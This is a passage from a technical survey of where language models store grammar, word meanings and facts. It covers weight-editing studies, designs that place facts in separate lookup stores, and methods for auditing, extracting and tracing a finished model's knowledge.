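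This is evidence for separate directions within shared matrices. It undermines a strong version of the shared-storage claim, in which grammar and facts are so entangled that no change to the weights could affect one much more than the other. But the division is between what many examples use and what few use, so a well-known capital can be on the same side as a rule of grammar. A rare irregular plural might be on the other side, though the study did not test this.

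It tested grammar very little. The closest test was a task on the order of adjectives, where accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. The samples of edited output remain mostly fluent. For example, given the start of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model placed Privet Drive in "London", which is factually wrong but grammatical. But perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the deleted directions contributed something to general prediction. Running BLiMP on the edited model would give a much better idea of whether it still handles agreement after losing rare facts.

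The edit also left most factual answers intact. It covered three of 32 layers, and the researchers chose those three by trying various combinations. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring some of the deleted material back.

### How word pieces become words

Many words have no static embedding of their own, a problem that arises for word meanings but not for grammar or facts. A model may receive "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which means much alone. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) investigated where a model combines such pieces into a word.

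They first checked whether Llama-2 7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier that compared hidden states at the last token told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy in layer 13. At the second-to-last token, accuracy was at most 61%, so the model responds to the completed word and not just to pieces that often occur together.

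They also split ordinary words artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the hidden state at the last piece was closer to the original word's static embedding than to any other in more than 80% of cases. For words missing from the vocabulary, they inserted the hidden state into a new prompt and had the model repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model spelled out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of these words, the model did not repeat the word correctly with the hidden state from any layer.

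According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention in the first two or three layers gathers a word's earlier pieces at its last piece. Feed-forward layers then add a vector for the whole word, usually a few layers before the word dominates the hidden state. When the researchers deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the word, in about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

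They call the result an inner lexicon, but it differs from the dictionary that Elman rejected because one word may draw on several vectors and layers. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of words before the full words, so the lexicon has no sharp boundary. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found the same division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers in 12 models, starting in layer 1 and concentrated in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Its depth depended on how a model encodes word positions, not on the model's size.

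One experiment connects this lexicon to facts. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked Llama-2 for their capitals. Its accuracy was 88%, which fell to 74% when they deleted random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name.

Recalling the capital depends on recognizing the country, but this does not show that the same weights store both. A model that fails to recognize "France" cannot look up its capital, even if the capital is stored in entirely different weights. The deletion also removed everything that a layer added at that token. An output that contains "France" may also contain associations with Paris, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

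It may be impossible in principle to separate word meanings from facts. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that part of the process of combining tokens into words is visible in the weights without running the model, and it applies the same idea of combining tokens to names such as "Beats Music". Combining "Beats" and "Music" into a representation of the company is hard to distinguish from the first stage of recalling facts about it, which Geva and colleagues placed at the last token of the subject's name.

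Words have something like a region of their own in the early layers. The order of processing, rather than the type of knowledge, probably explains much of this. A model has to identify a word before it can use stored information about it, so recognition comes early wherever that information is stored. Recognizing a word is also only part of knowing what it means.

### Teaching a model a word or a fact

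Another way to compare words and facts is to teach a model new ones while restricting which layers can change. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did this in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. The new words were invented names for existing concepts, and the new facts were invented links between a subject and an object. For each kind, they trained additions in the early, middle, late or all layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

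| Lesson and test (accuracy in %) | Early layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word, asked in unseen wordings | 97.2 | 76.3 | 99.7 |
| New fact, asked in unseen wordings | 32.4 | 52.1 | 89.6 |
| New fact, applied beyond the training pattern | 20.4 | 63.1 | 82.0 |

Training only the early layers taught the model a new word almost as well as training the whole network, but these were the worst layers to train for teaching it a fact. An invented name for an existing concept probably doesn't require changes to the later layers, because once the early layers turn the name into something like the concept's vector, the later layers can process it as they already process the concept. However, the model was much better at applying the new word beyond the training pattern when all layers were trained (85% accuracy) than when only the early layers were (41%).

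Late layers were better than early layers for applying facts in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, and early layers were better than late ones for learning words in four of the five. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in results (34%) than the kind of lesson did (25%), so findings about which layers do what in one model are an unreliable guide to another.

As with model editing, the best place to add new knowledge may differ from where pretraining stored existing knowledge. Ramnauth and Scassellati also warn against reading their results as evidence of isolated modules. Their experiment shows that words and facts differ in which regions can best support a change, but it doesn't show whether they also differ in directions or mechanisms.

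### Whether grammar works more like rules

Linguists have long argued over whether language consists of discrete symbols and rules or of fuzzy, overlapping patterns. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, proposes that it has both and that language models adapt to each. Agreement is close to all or nothing, since "a student are" is wrong, whereas no rule determines when to write "swift" instead of "fast". Models should therefore encode grammar in a nearly symbolic way and word meaning in a more distributed one.

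Boleda uses "near-symbolic" to mean that a small part of the network is causally involved in one linguistic construction. In an older translation network, for example, changing one neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from "las partes interesadas" into "los partidos interesados". The article, noun and adjective all switched from feminine to masculine, and the meaning changed too, because "partidos" are political parties.

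The best-understood mechanism is in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads identify the names, others discount the name that occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output. This differs from the usual account of factual recall because the answer is already in the prompt, so the heads need to store a procedure but don't need to store any information about Mary.

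When researchers disabled some of the attention heads in this circuit, backup heads partly took over. A study of GPT-2 small found that about 90% of the model's attention heads had more than one function. Near-symbolic processing can therefore use weights that also serve other functions. If Boleda's proposal is correct, it would support separate mechanisms, but those mechanisms could still share regions of the model.

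Facts do not clearly belong to either half of the scheme. Boleda points out that reference is discrete, because whether Elizabeth Blackburn won a Nobel prize depends on which Elizabeth Blackburn one means, with no intermediate cases. This does not imply that facts about individuals have compact, symbol-like storage, since a fact can be discrete in content and still depend on many layers, as most of the tracing experiments suggest. The curvature study reports that few examples use the directions for rare facts, but this does not mean that those directions involve few weights.

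In a talk under the same title, Boleda (2026) was much less confident. One study had found a clear near-symbolic mechanism in several models, but it favoured frequent words such as "the" rather than applying a rule of grammar. In ongoing work, Boleda and three colleagues traced how much of a network contributes to each prediction and found little sign that near-symbolic processing is widespread. Early results were also unpromising for the idea that grammar involves smaller parts of the network than word meaning does.

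Boleda also presented a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and 69% of the articles covered only English. Niu and colleagues found the two number neurons in BERT, for English determiners, so their finding comes from the best-studied part of the field.

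## Models built with a separate store for facts

If grammar, word meanings and facts share weights in an ordinary transformer, the reason could be that learning from text requires it, or just that nothing in the design keeps them apart. Several research groups have built models with a separate store for knowledge, mostly to make them cheaper to run or easier to correct. These models also help test which explanation is right. If facts can be moved to the separate store while the rest of the model still handles language well, the sharing is due to the design and is not a requirement of learning from text. The results depend heavily on how each group decided what to put in the separate store, since a training program has no direct way to identify facts.

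### A lookup table for phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, a design that adds a large table of vectors to a transformer. The researchers, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers piecing together familiar phrases.

Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. Engram first treats variants such as "Wales" and "wales" as the same token, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. It then takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales". A table with a row for every possible three-token sequence would need almost a million billion rows, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into a row number in a much smaller table. Unrelated phrases sometimes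 get the same row, so Engram has eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others. Engram joins the 16 rows end to end into one long vector, e.

This lookup depends only on the tokens, so e is the same in every text that contains the phrase. A gate then adapts it to the context. Two trained matrices turn e into a key k and a value v, and the model compares the key with the current hidden state h, which reflects the preceding text:

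α = σ(h·k / √d)

As in word2vec, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before computing α, the model rescales h and k, which have d values each, to a standard length. It then adds αv to the hidden state, along with a small contribution from neighbouring positions. In the main Engram model d is 2,560, so the number inside σ is about 50.6 times the cosine of the angle between h and k, ignoring some trained scale factors. A cosine of 0.05 gives α = 0.93, which keeps v at nearly full strength, while a cosine of −0.05 gives α = 0.07, which scales it down to almost nothing.

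In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens widest at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way". They picked the gates with the clearest pattern, and some others in the model show no interpretable pattern.

Engram's base model is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many feed-forward networks, the experts, and most are inactive for any given token. Cheng and colleagues moved some of the inactive parameters from experts to the table, keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. Models did best with 20–25% of the inactive parameters in the table. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.7248 to 1.7109. With about 60% in the table, the loss was roughly the same as with no table, so a table can replace some of the experts but not most of them.

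They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens, one with a table and one without.

| Test (score in %) | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Harder school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
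| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Questions that include many rare subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Scores improved least on the last two tests, where a memory for facts should help most. On the whole, reasoning improved more than the recall of single facts, although scores on two Chinese exam tests rose by 4.0 and 4.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work the table saves the model. They cite an earlier study in which a model needed about six layers to get from representing "Wales" as the country to representing Diana, Princess of Wales. They also found that, at the ends of names, hidden states in layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without one. The table seems to take over some of the combining of pieces into words and names that Kaplan and colleagues found in the early layers, leaving more layers for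 everything else.

### Switching the table off

When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output in the trained model, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge. They caution that switching it off puts the model in a state it never trained in, which could disturb its output in other ways, so they concentrate on the two kinds of test that were affected most and least.

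The comparison between the two complete models is another reason to doubt that the table stores the facts. The model without a table scored 48.8% on TriviaQA and Engram, which has one, scored 50.7%, so experts alone can store nearly as many of these facts as experts and a table together. With its table off, Engram scored about 15%, or 29% of its full score. The trained model therefore depends heavily on the table, but the answers may still be elsewhere. Removing the vector that identifies "Alexander the Great" would block recall of Alexander's birthplace wherever the model stores it, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with the names of countries.

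Each row of Engram's table belongs to one or more word sequences, rather than to a fact with a subject, relation and object. Training can put anything in a row that helps to predict the text that follows, including who Alexander was and how a sentence continues after "By the way". Engram therefore separates fixed phrases from the rest of the model's knowledge, and its table mixes what linguists call lexical knowledge, about words, with encyclopedic knowledge, about the world.

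An even simpler memory supports this reading. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's own static embeddings for the last few tokens and added the result to the hidden state whenever the two pointed in similar directions. Without training or a new table, this raised six existing models' average scores over ten tests by 1.0 to 1.7 points. One model gained 6.6 points on a difficult science test, but none gained more than 0.3 on PopQA. An average of existing embeddings cannot contain facts that the model lacked, so some of the benefit of phrase lookups probably comes from making recent word sequences easier to use. Engram's trained vectors could also hold facts.

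The benefit is also uneven. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, added their own copy of Engram to ordinary transformers. It reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.19 to 22.29 in a model with 340 million parameters, but made no real difference in one with a billion (15.57 without the table, 15.60 with it). They attribute this to Engram's single gate, which can only scale a phrase's whole vector up or down. For "the bank", it cannot keep the financial meaning while suppressing the riverside one. Even so, Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram, and Qu and colleagues report a similar table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Findings about where GPT-2 XL or GPT-J recalls a fact may not apply to models with such tables.

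### Leaving facts out of the loss

A more direct way to keep facts out of the weights is to stop training the model to predict them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, with a design they later renamed limited memory language models.

GPT-4o first marked facts in a small sample of text. A smaller model, trained to do the same, then marked them in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value. The smaller model also inserted a lookup into the text before each fact's value. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the lookup comes before the original date and contains the entity "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value that the database returns.

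Training uses the usual loss for every token except those of the returned value. The model therefore learns to write the query and to predict the date in the sentence, but it only has to copy that date from the preceding lookup, so the loss does little to reward storing Napoleon's birthday in the weights. When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, or the word "unknown" if nothing is close enough.

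Zhao and colleagues compared four models that look up facts in a separate store with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same articles. Lookups reduced perplexity by an average of 1.98 points. At the largest size, 382 million parameters, the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supported (the FactScore) was 31.9% with lookups and 14.0% without. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. On five tests of common sense and simple science, the average score was 37.8% with lookups and 37.7% without.

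Only the last result bears on shared storage. It is weaker evidence than it appears because random guessing would score 30.7%, so neither model had much ability to lose.

### Searching with a hidden state

A written query works only for facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and only if the model words it well. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written query with a vector. When the model produces a special token that starts a lookup, the program takes the hidden state at that token and searches an index for the most similar stored vector. It then inserts the short text stored with that vector, and the model continues writing.

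The stored vectors come from the same model. After training, the program runs the model over the whole corpus and saves the hidden state just before each marked fact, along with the words of the fact. Wikipedia alone gives about 240 million entries. To make the search work, another model writes a question for each fact during data preparation. During training, an extra loss term pulls the hidden state before each fact towards the vector for that fact's question and away from the vectors for other questions.

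The table compares models with 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. The right column shows the same model as the middle column, with lookups blocked.

| Test (score in %) | Ordinary model | With lookups | Lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA, rare subjects only | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Difficult short questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
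| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Supported claims in biographies (FactScore) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Common sense and simple science, average | 41.8 | 40.6 | – |

Perplexity on articles from the Simple English Wikipedia fell from 14.0 to 10.5. This excludes the difficulty of predicting where a lookup should start, but a stricter measure that includes it ranks the models in the same order. Feldman and colleagues also trained a pair of models on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. This pair provides a better test of general ability because the scores are well above chance. On common sense and simple science, the ordinary model averaged 55.0% and the one with lookups averaged 55.1%.

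This is the best evidence that learning from text does not force a model to keep specific facts in the same weights as everything else. But the evidence comes from small models, and the multiple-choice tests do not measure grammar directly. The boundary between specific facts and everything else also came from large models trained in the ordinary way. GPT-4o and later Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the examples of what counts as a fact, and the new models learned where to look things up by training on text that was already marked. General knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother, stays in the weights by design, along with word meanings and grammar.

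Some specific facts also stay in the model itself, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. With lookups blocked, Feldman and colleagues' model still completed 27.4% of the T-REx statements. Some of these answers may be guesses from clues in names, the problem that LAMA-UHN was designed to reduce. Others probably come from facts that the software failed to mark, which the model learns in the usual way, although the software missed only 19 of 723 facts in a check of 25 documents. Some of the questions written for the search also gave away information that appeared later in the document. Oddly, the model with lookups blocked had a better FactScore than the ordinary one. FactScore measures the share of a model's claims that are right, so a model that makes safer claims can score well without knowing more.

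The facts are stored outside the network, but finding them still depends on similar contexts. The search succeeds when the text before the lookup resembles the text before the same fact somewhere in the corpus, and it fails as the distributional hypothesis would suggest. When asked who wrote *Rage*, meaning the novel by Jonathan Kellerman, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with that title. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved a cinematographer and then details of a photographic magazine. The model got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. It retrieved the wrong text for 32 of them, failed to look up the right thing for 12, and misused a correct result for one.

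### Deleting an entry

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They put the authors' details in the database, fine-tuned a model to use them, and then deleted the entries for 10 authors, or 5% of the set. Without further training, the model's answers about those authors could not be distinguished by a statistical test from the answers of a model that had never trained on them, and its scores on other authors and on general knowledge did not fall. Retraining an ordinary model to forget the same authors somewhat damaged the rest of its knowledge.

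The test suits this design unusually well because it uses fictional authors who appear nowhere else, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained everything there was to know about them. Deleting a real fact from Feldman and colleagues' index could mean finding hundreds of entries, one for each sentence that mentions it, and other entries may still imply it. Deleting entries also does not remove facts that training left in the weights. The design does provide a list that people can read and search, and the 2026 version records the source document for each entry.

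### Blocks of weights for each topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, moved knowledge out of the main model without marking any facts. They divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters of similar texts, then divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, down to a fourth level with 65,536 clusters. A cluster can have its own block of extra feed-forward neurons. For each document or question, a program finds the matching clusters and attaches their blocks to a small base model. A text about helium might get one block for science, one for chemistry and one for gases, though the real clusters have no labels.

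Their smallest model had 160 million parameters and used three levels, with block sizes in the ratio 256 : 64 : 16. One document therefore uses 256 + 64 + 16 = 336 units of memory, while the whole bank has

16 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 4,096 × 16 = 86,016 units

That is about 18 million of 4.6 billion parameters, or one in 256. The base model learns from every document, but each block learns only from documents in its cluster, so unrelated text does not overwrite it.

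Any model might improve with 18 million more parameters, so as a control, Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic block of that size, which stays the same for every text.

| Base model | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, topic blocks | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, topic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
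| 410 million | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Topic blocks added about 4 points on tests of specific knowledge and less than 1 point on the other tests. This grouping is rough, since the "specific knowledge" tests include one of physical common sense, but the difference held at all three sizes.

The gain from memory was much larger for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. On the elements that the training text mentions least, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% without memory and 83% with it. Pouransari and colleagues also attached memory blocks to models that were already trained, and froze those models' weights. Google's Gemma 3 270M went from 1.7% to 49.2% on atomic numbers, and all of that gain must have come from the blocks, because nothing else changed. Its average score on common knowledge hardly changed. In two other models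 that average fell by 1.3 and 1.8 points, possibly because the blocks learned from lower-quality text than the models had.

To test whether the knowledge was stored where it was designed to be, the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank in the 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, a result they call preliminary. The clustering determines this location, so nobody had to search for it, but it is large. A sixteenth of the bank is about 800 million parameters, nearly twice the size of the base model, and it also contains whatever else helped to predict documents on related topics, including their vocabulary and style.

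### Why a forced separation failed

The designs described so far add a store and fill it during training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) instead tried to reserve part of an ordinary network for passages that the model memorizes word for word, so that a developer could delete them later.

Ghosal and colleagues first used ordinary training. They trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories and another 100 stories repeated 128 times each, so that the model memorized the repeated ones. In a second version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorized text and removed them. One of their two search methods removed the random strings with little harm to the model. The natural stories were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a model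 memorizes normal prose partly with the same machinery it uses to write normal prose. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that training does not settle on a solution that keeps memorization separate, even when one exists. These results give limited support to the shared-storage claim for ordinary training.

Dividing the neurons in advance did not solve the problem. In this design, repeated stories update only the memorization neurons, and all other text updates only the general ones. The general neurons learned less because they were not updated on the repeated stories, which are also good examples of English. Deleting the memorization neurons still harmed the model's predictions on new text, and the harm grew as training went on.

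The second failure is surprising, since the general neurons had never been updated on a repeated story. It can happen because separate updates do not make the two sets of neurons independent if both are active at once. Suppose a layer's output should be 10 and the memorization neurons, which stay switched on, contribute 3. Training then adjusts the general neurons to contribute 7. Deleting the memorization neurons leaves an output of 7, although the general neurons could have produced 10 if they had trained alone.

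Ghosal and colleagues' method avoids this by changing which neurons are active. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are general neurons, which are active for every text. The other 30% form a pool of "memorization sinks", and each document activates its own fixed selection of them whenever it appears. The general neurons learn from all the text but cannot rely on any particular sink being active. Information specific to one document builds up in its sinks, where fewer other documents overwrite it. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

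Models trained this way predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, but they had not fully forgotten the repeated stories. In the small experiment, the loss on those stories rose to only about 66% of its level in a model that had never memorized them. With models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new text, which leaves up to half of the memorization, by this measure, in the general neurons. The method also depends on recognizing repeated documents. It tolerated errors in 10% of the labels but worked much less well with errors in 50%. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether a determined person could still extract the deleted passages.

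Even if it worked perfectly, the method would not isolate most facts. The sinks collect what is specific to one document, while the general neurons learn what recurs across many. Thousands of documents state in different words that Paris is the capital of France, so the general neurons would learn that fact much as they learn a rule of grammar. The study of loss curvature similarly distinguished what many examples use from what only a few use. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling text by topic instead, so that all documents on a subject share the same sinks. To isolate a single fact this way, someone would first have to identify every document that states it.

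## Auditing what a finished model knows

People usually audit a finished model for a specific reason. A company may want to check that its chatbot names the right chief executive. If a model makes a false claim about someone, that person may want to know where the claim came from and, later, whether the developer has removed it. Such audits involve four questions. Has the model encoded the fact, meaning that its weights hold enough to reproduce it under some conditions? Can the model recall the fact when a user asks? Which training text did the fact come from? If the developer tried to remove the fact, is it gone?

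### Missing facts and facts out of reach

When a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may be absent from its weights, or it may be present but not brought out by the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark built to distinguish these cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the researchers give a model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and have it continue the text. In a second encoding task, they turn the last sentence of the passage into a question. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions, two whose answer is the bassist (direct) and two whose answer is the band (reverse).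 The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times, and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks, and as known only if it passes all four recall questions. The recall tests run with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. Encoding is always measured without thinking, so that the model cannot work out the answer from other facts. This gives five profiles:

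| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, increasing the model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures became more common.

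Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models do badly on rarely mentioned facts may therefore reflect poor recall as well as missing knowledge, at least in recent models.

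The scoring rule accounts for some of this gap, because a model needs one pass out of two for encoding and four out of four for recall. Suppose a model passes questions of either type 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% of the time for rare ones, with each answer independent of the others. It would be scored as encoding 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of popular facts and 1 − 0.15² = 97.75% of rare ones, but as recalling only 0.95⁴ = 81% and 0.85⁴ = 52%. These scores resemble the published pattern, even though the model is equally accurate on both types of question. Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the example exaggerates the effect, but an auditor should still report the pass rate for each question as well as the profile.

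There are two direct and two reverse questions, which makes the two kinds easier to compare. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that the models have the association in both directions.

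Co-occurrence offers a simple explanation for the multiple-choice result. A model that associates "Bobby Paterson" more strongly with "Love and Money" than with "Deacon Blue" can choose the right band without representing who formed what, and PMI is the same in both directions. Producing the name unprompted is harder because the model has to find it among all possible continuations. The distributional account therefore helps explain recognition and the effect of rarity, but it doesn't specify which questions will elicit a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall suffers when a question departs from the patterns in the training text. But wording alone made no significant difference in their tests, so the departures that matter seem to be larger, such as reversing the direction of the question or removing the surrounding passage.

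Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones. Models designed for thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Their answers also became more consistent, so more varied guessing alone does not explain the gains. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. However, facts that a model can reproduce from a passage may also be easier to deduce, and the comparison cannot fully rule that out.

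### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that a model's hidden states contain but its outputs do not express. They measured knowledge of a fact by how often the right answer scores higher than a wrong one, across all pairs of right and wrong answers. The score can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on a linear probe applied to the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer.

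Their example question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Proposed answer | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |

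Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model assigns "Volvo" a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than none, so ranking by probability gets 3/8 of the pairs right. The probe ranks all eight correctly. However, both right answers share a word with the question, so a probe could succeed here with a shallow rule. The overall results are more informative than this example.

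Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score beat every external one for every model and relation, by 40% on average, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a 40% gap could be between scores of 0.50 and 0.70, and does not mean that the models held 40% more facts. The best external method was asking the model whether a proposed answer was true, so a model can be better at checking an answer than at producing one.

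For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer by hand, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. An auditor who had sampled 1,000 answers would have found no sign of these facts. But the probe only had to compare supplied answers, which is easier than finding the right name.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this hidden knowledge is ordinary knowledge that a better prompt would retrieve. The two studies are compatible, but their percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared. Anyone who can query a commercial model can give it a passage to complete, while probing requires access to its hidden states.

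### Extracting beliefs in bulk

Tests with prepared questions can find only the facts that someone thought to ask about, and asking a model to describe its own knowledge is no substitute. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT how many people it knew of and got no useful number. They then counted 1.2 million people in GPTKB v1.5, a database of 100 million statements extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

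The extraction works like a web crawler. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the first run, on GPT-4o-mini, which began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. A program prompts the model for facts about Bush, each with a subject, relation and object. It then prompts for facts about each new name among the objects, and repeats. The run produced 101 million statements in 27 hours and cost $3,500. The later run on GPT-4.1 cost over $14,000.

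Ghosh and colleagues had another model compare samples of GPT-4.1's statements with web search results, and it judged 75% to be true. Accuracy stayed about the same as the crawl moved further from its starting point. They also checked statements by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these the object was wrong, but often closely related to the right one. For example, the database lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but for a different district and in the 19th century. The distributional account predicts this sort of error, in which a model chooses the wrong name from a group of related ones.

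The database also has large gaps. Spouse statements should come in pairs, one for each person, but only 16% had their counterpart. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name for 9% and no name for 13%, and made up the rest. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, notes that a different prompt could extract more, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model knows. An auditor can therefore use the database to show that a model made a statement, but not that the model lacks a fact.

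Some apparent errors come from names that refer to several things. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives each entity a description, which separates Munich the city from *Munich* the film. People who checked 200 of its 38.4 million statements found 94.5% to be true. An automatic judge accepted 92.8% of a larger sample, but only 80% when it did not see the description of the subject. Some statements counted as errors in the earlier database, which scored 75%, may therefore be true of a different thing with the same name, but the two databases' scores cannot be compared directly because the samples and judges differed. GPTKB 2.0 also records the prompts and the chain of names that led to each statement, which makes the extraction easy to check but does not identify the text the model learned the statement from.

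### From a stated fact to its source

Fact tracing is the search for the training text that taught a model a fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) set out the task. If the training text is available, an auditor can search it for passages that contain the same words as the fact. This finds passages that state the fact, whether or not they affected the model.

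Influence methods estimate how training on a passage affects the model's answer. The passage and the answer each have a gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the passage should make the answer more probable. The similarity can be scored with a dot product. Suppose a model has two weights, and the answer becomes more probable when they move along (1, 1). A passage that pushes them along (2, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, and one that pushes them along (1, −1) scores 1 − 1 = 0. Most methods also correct for the curvature of the loss.

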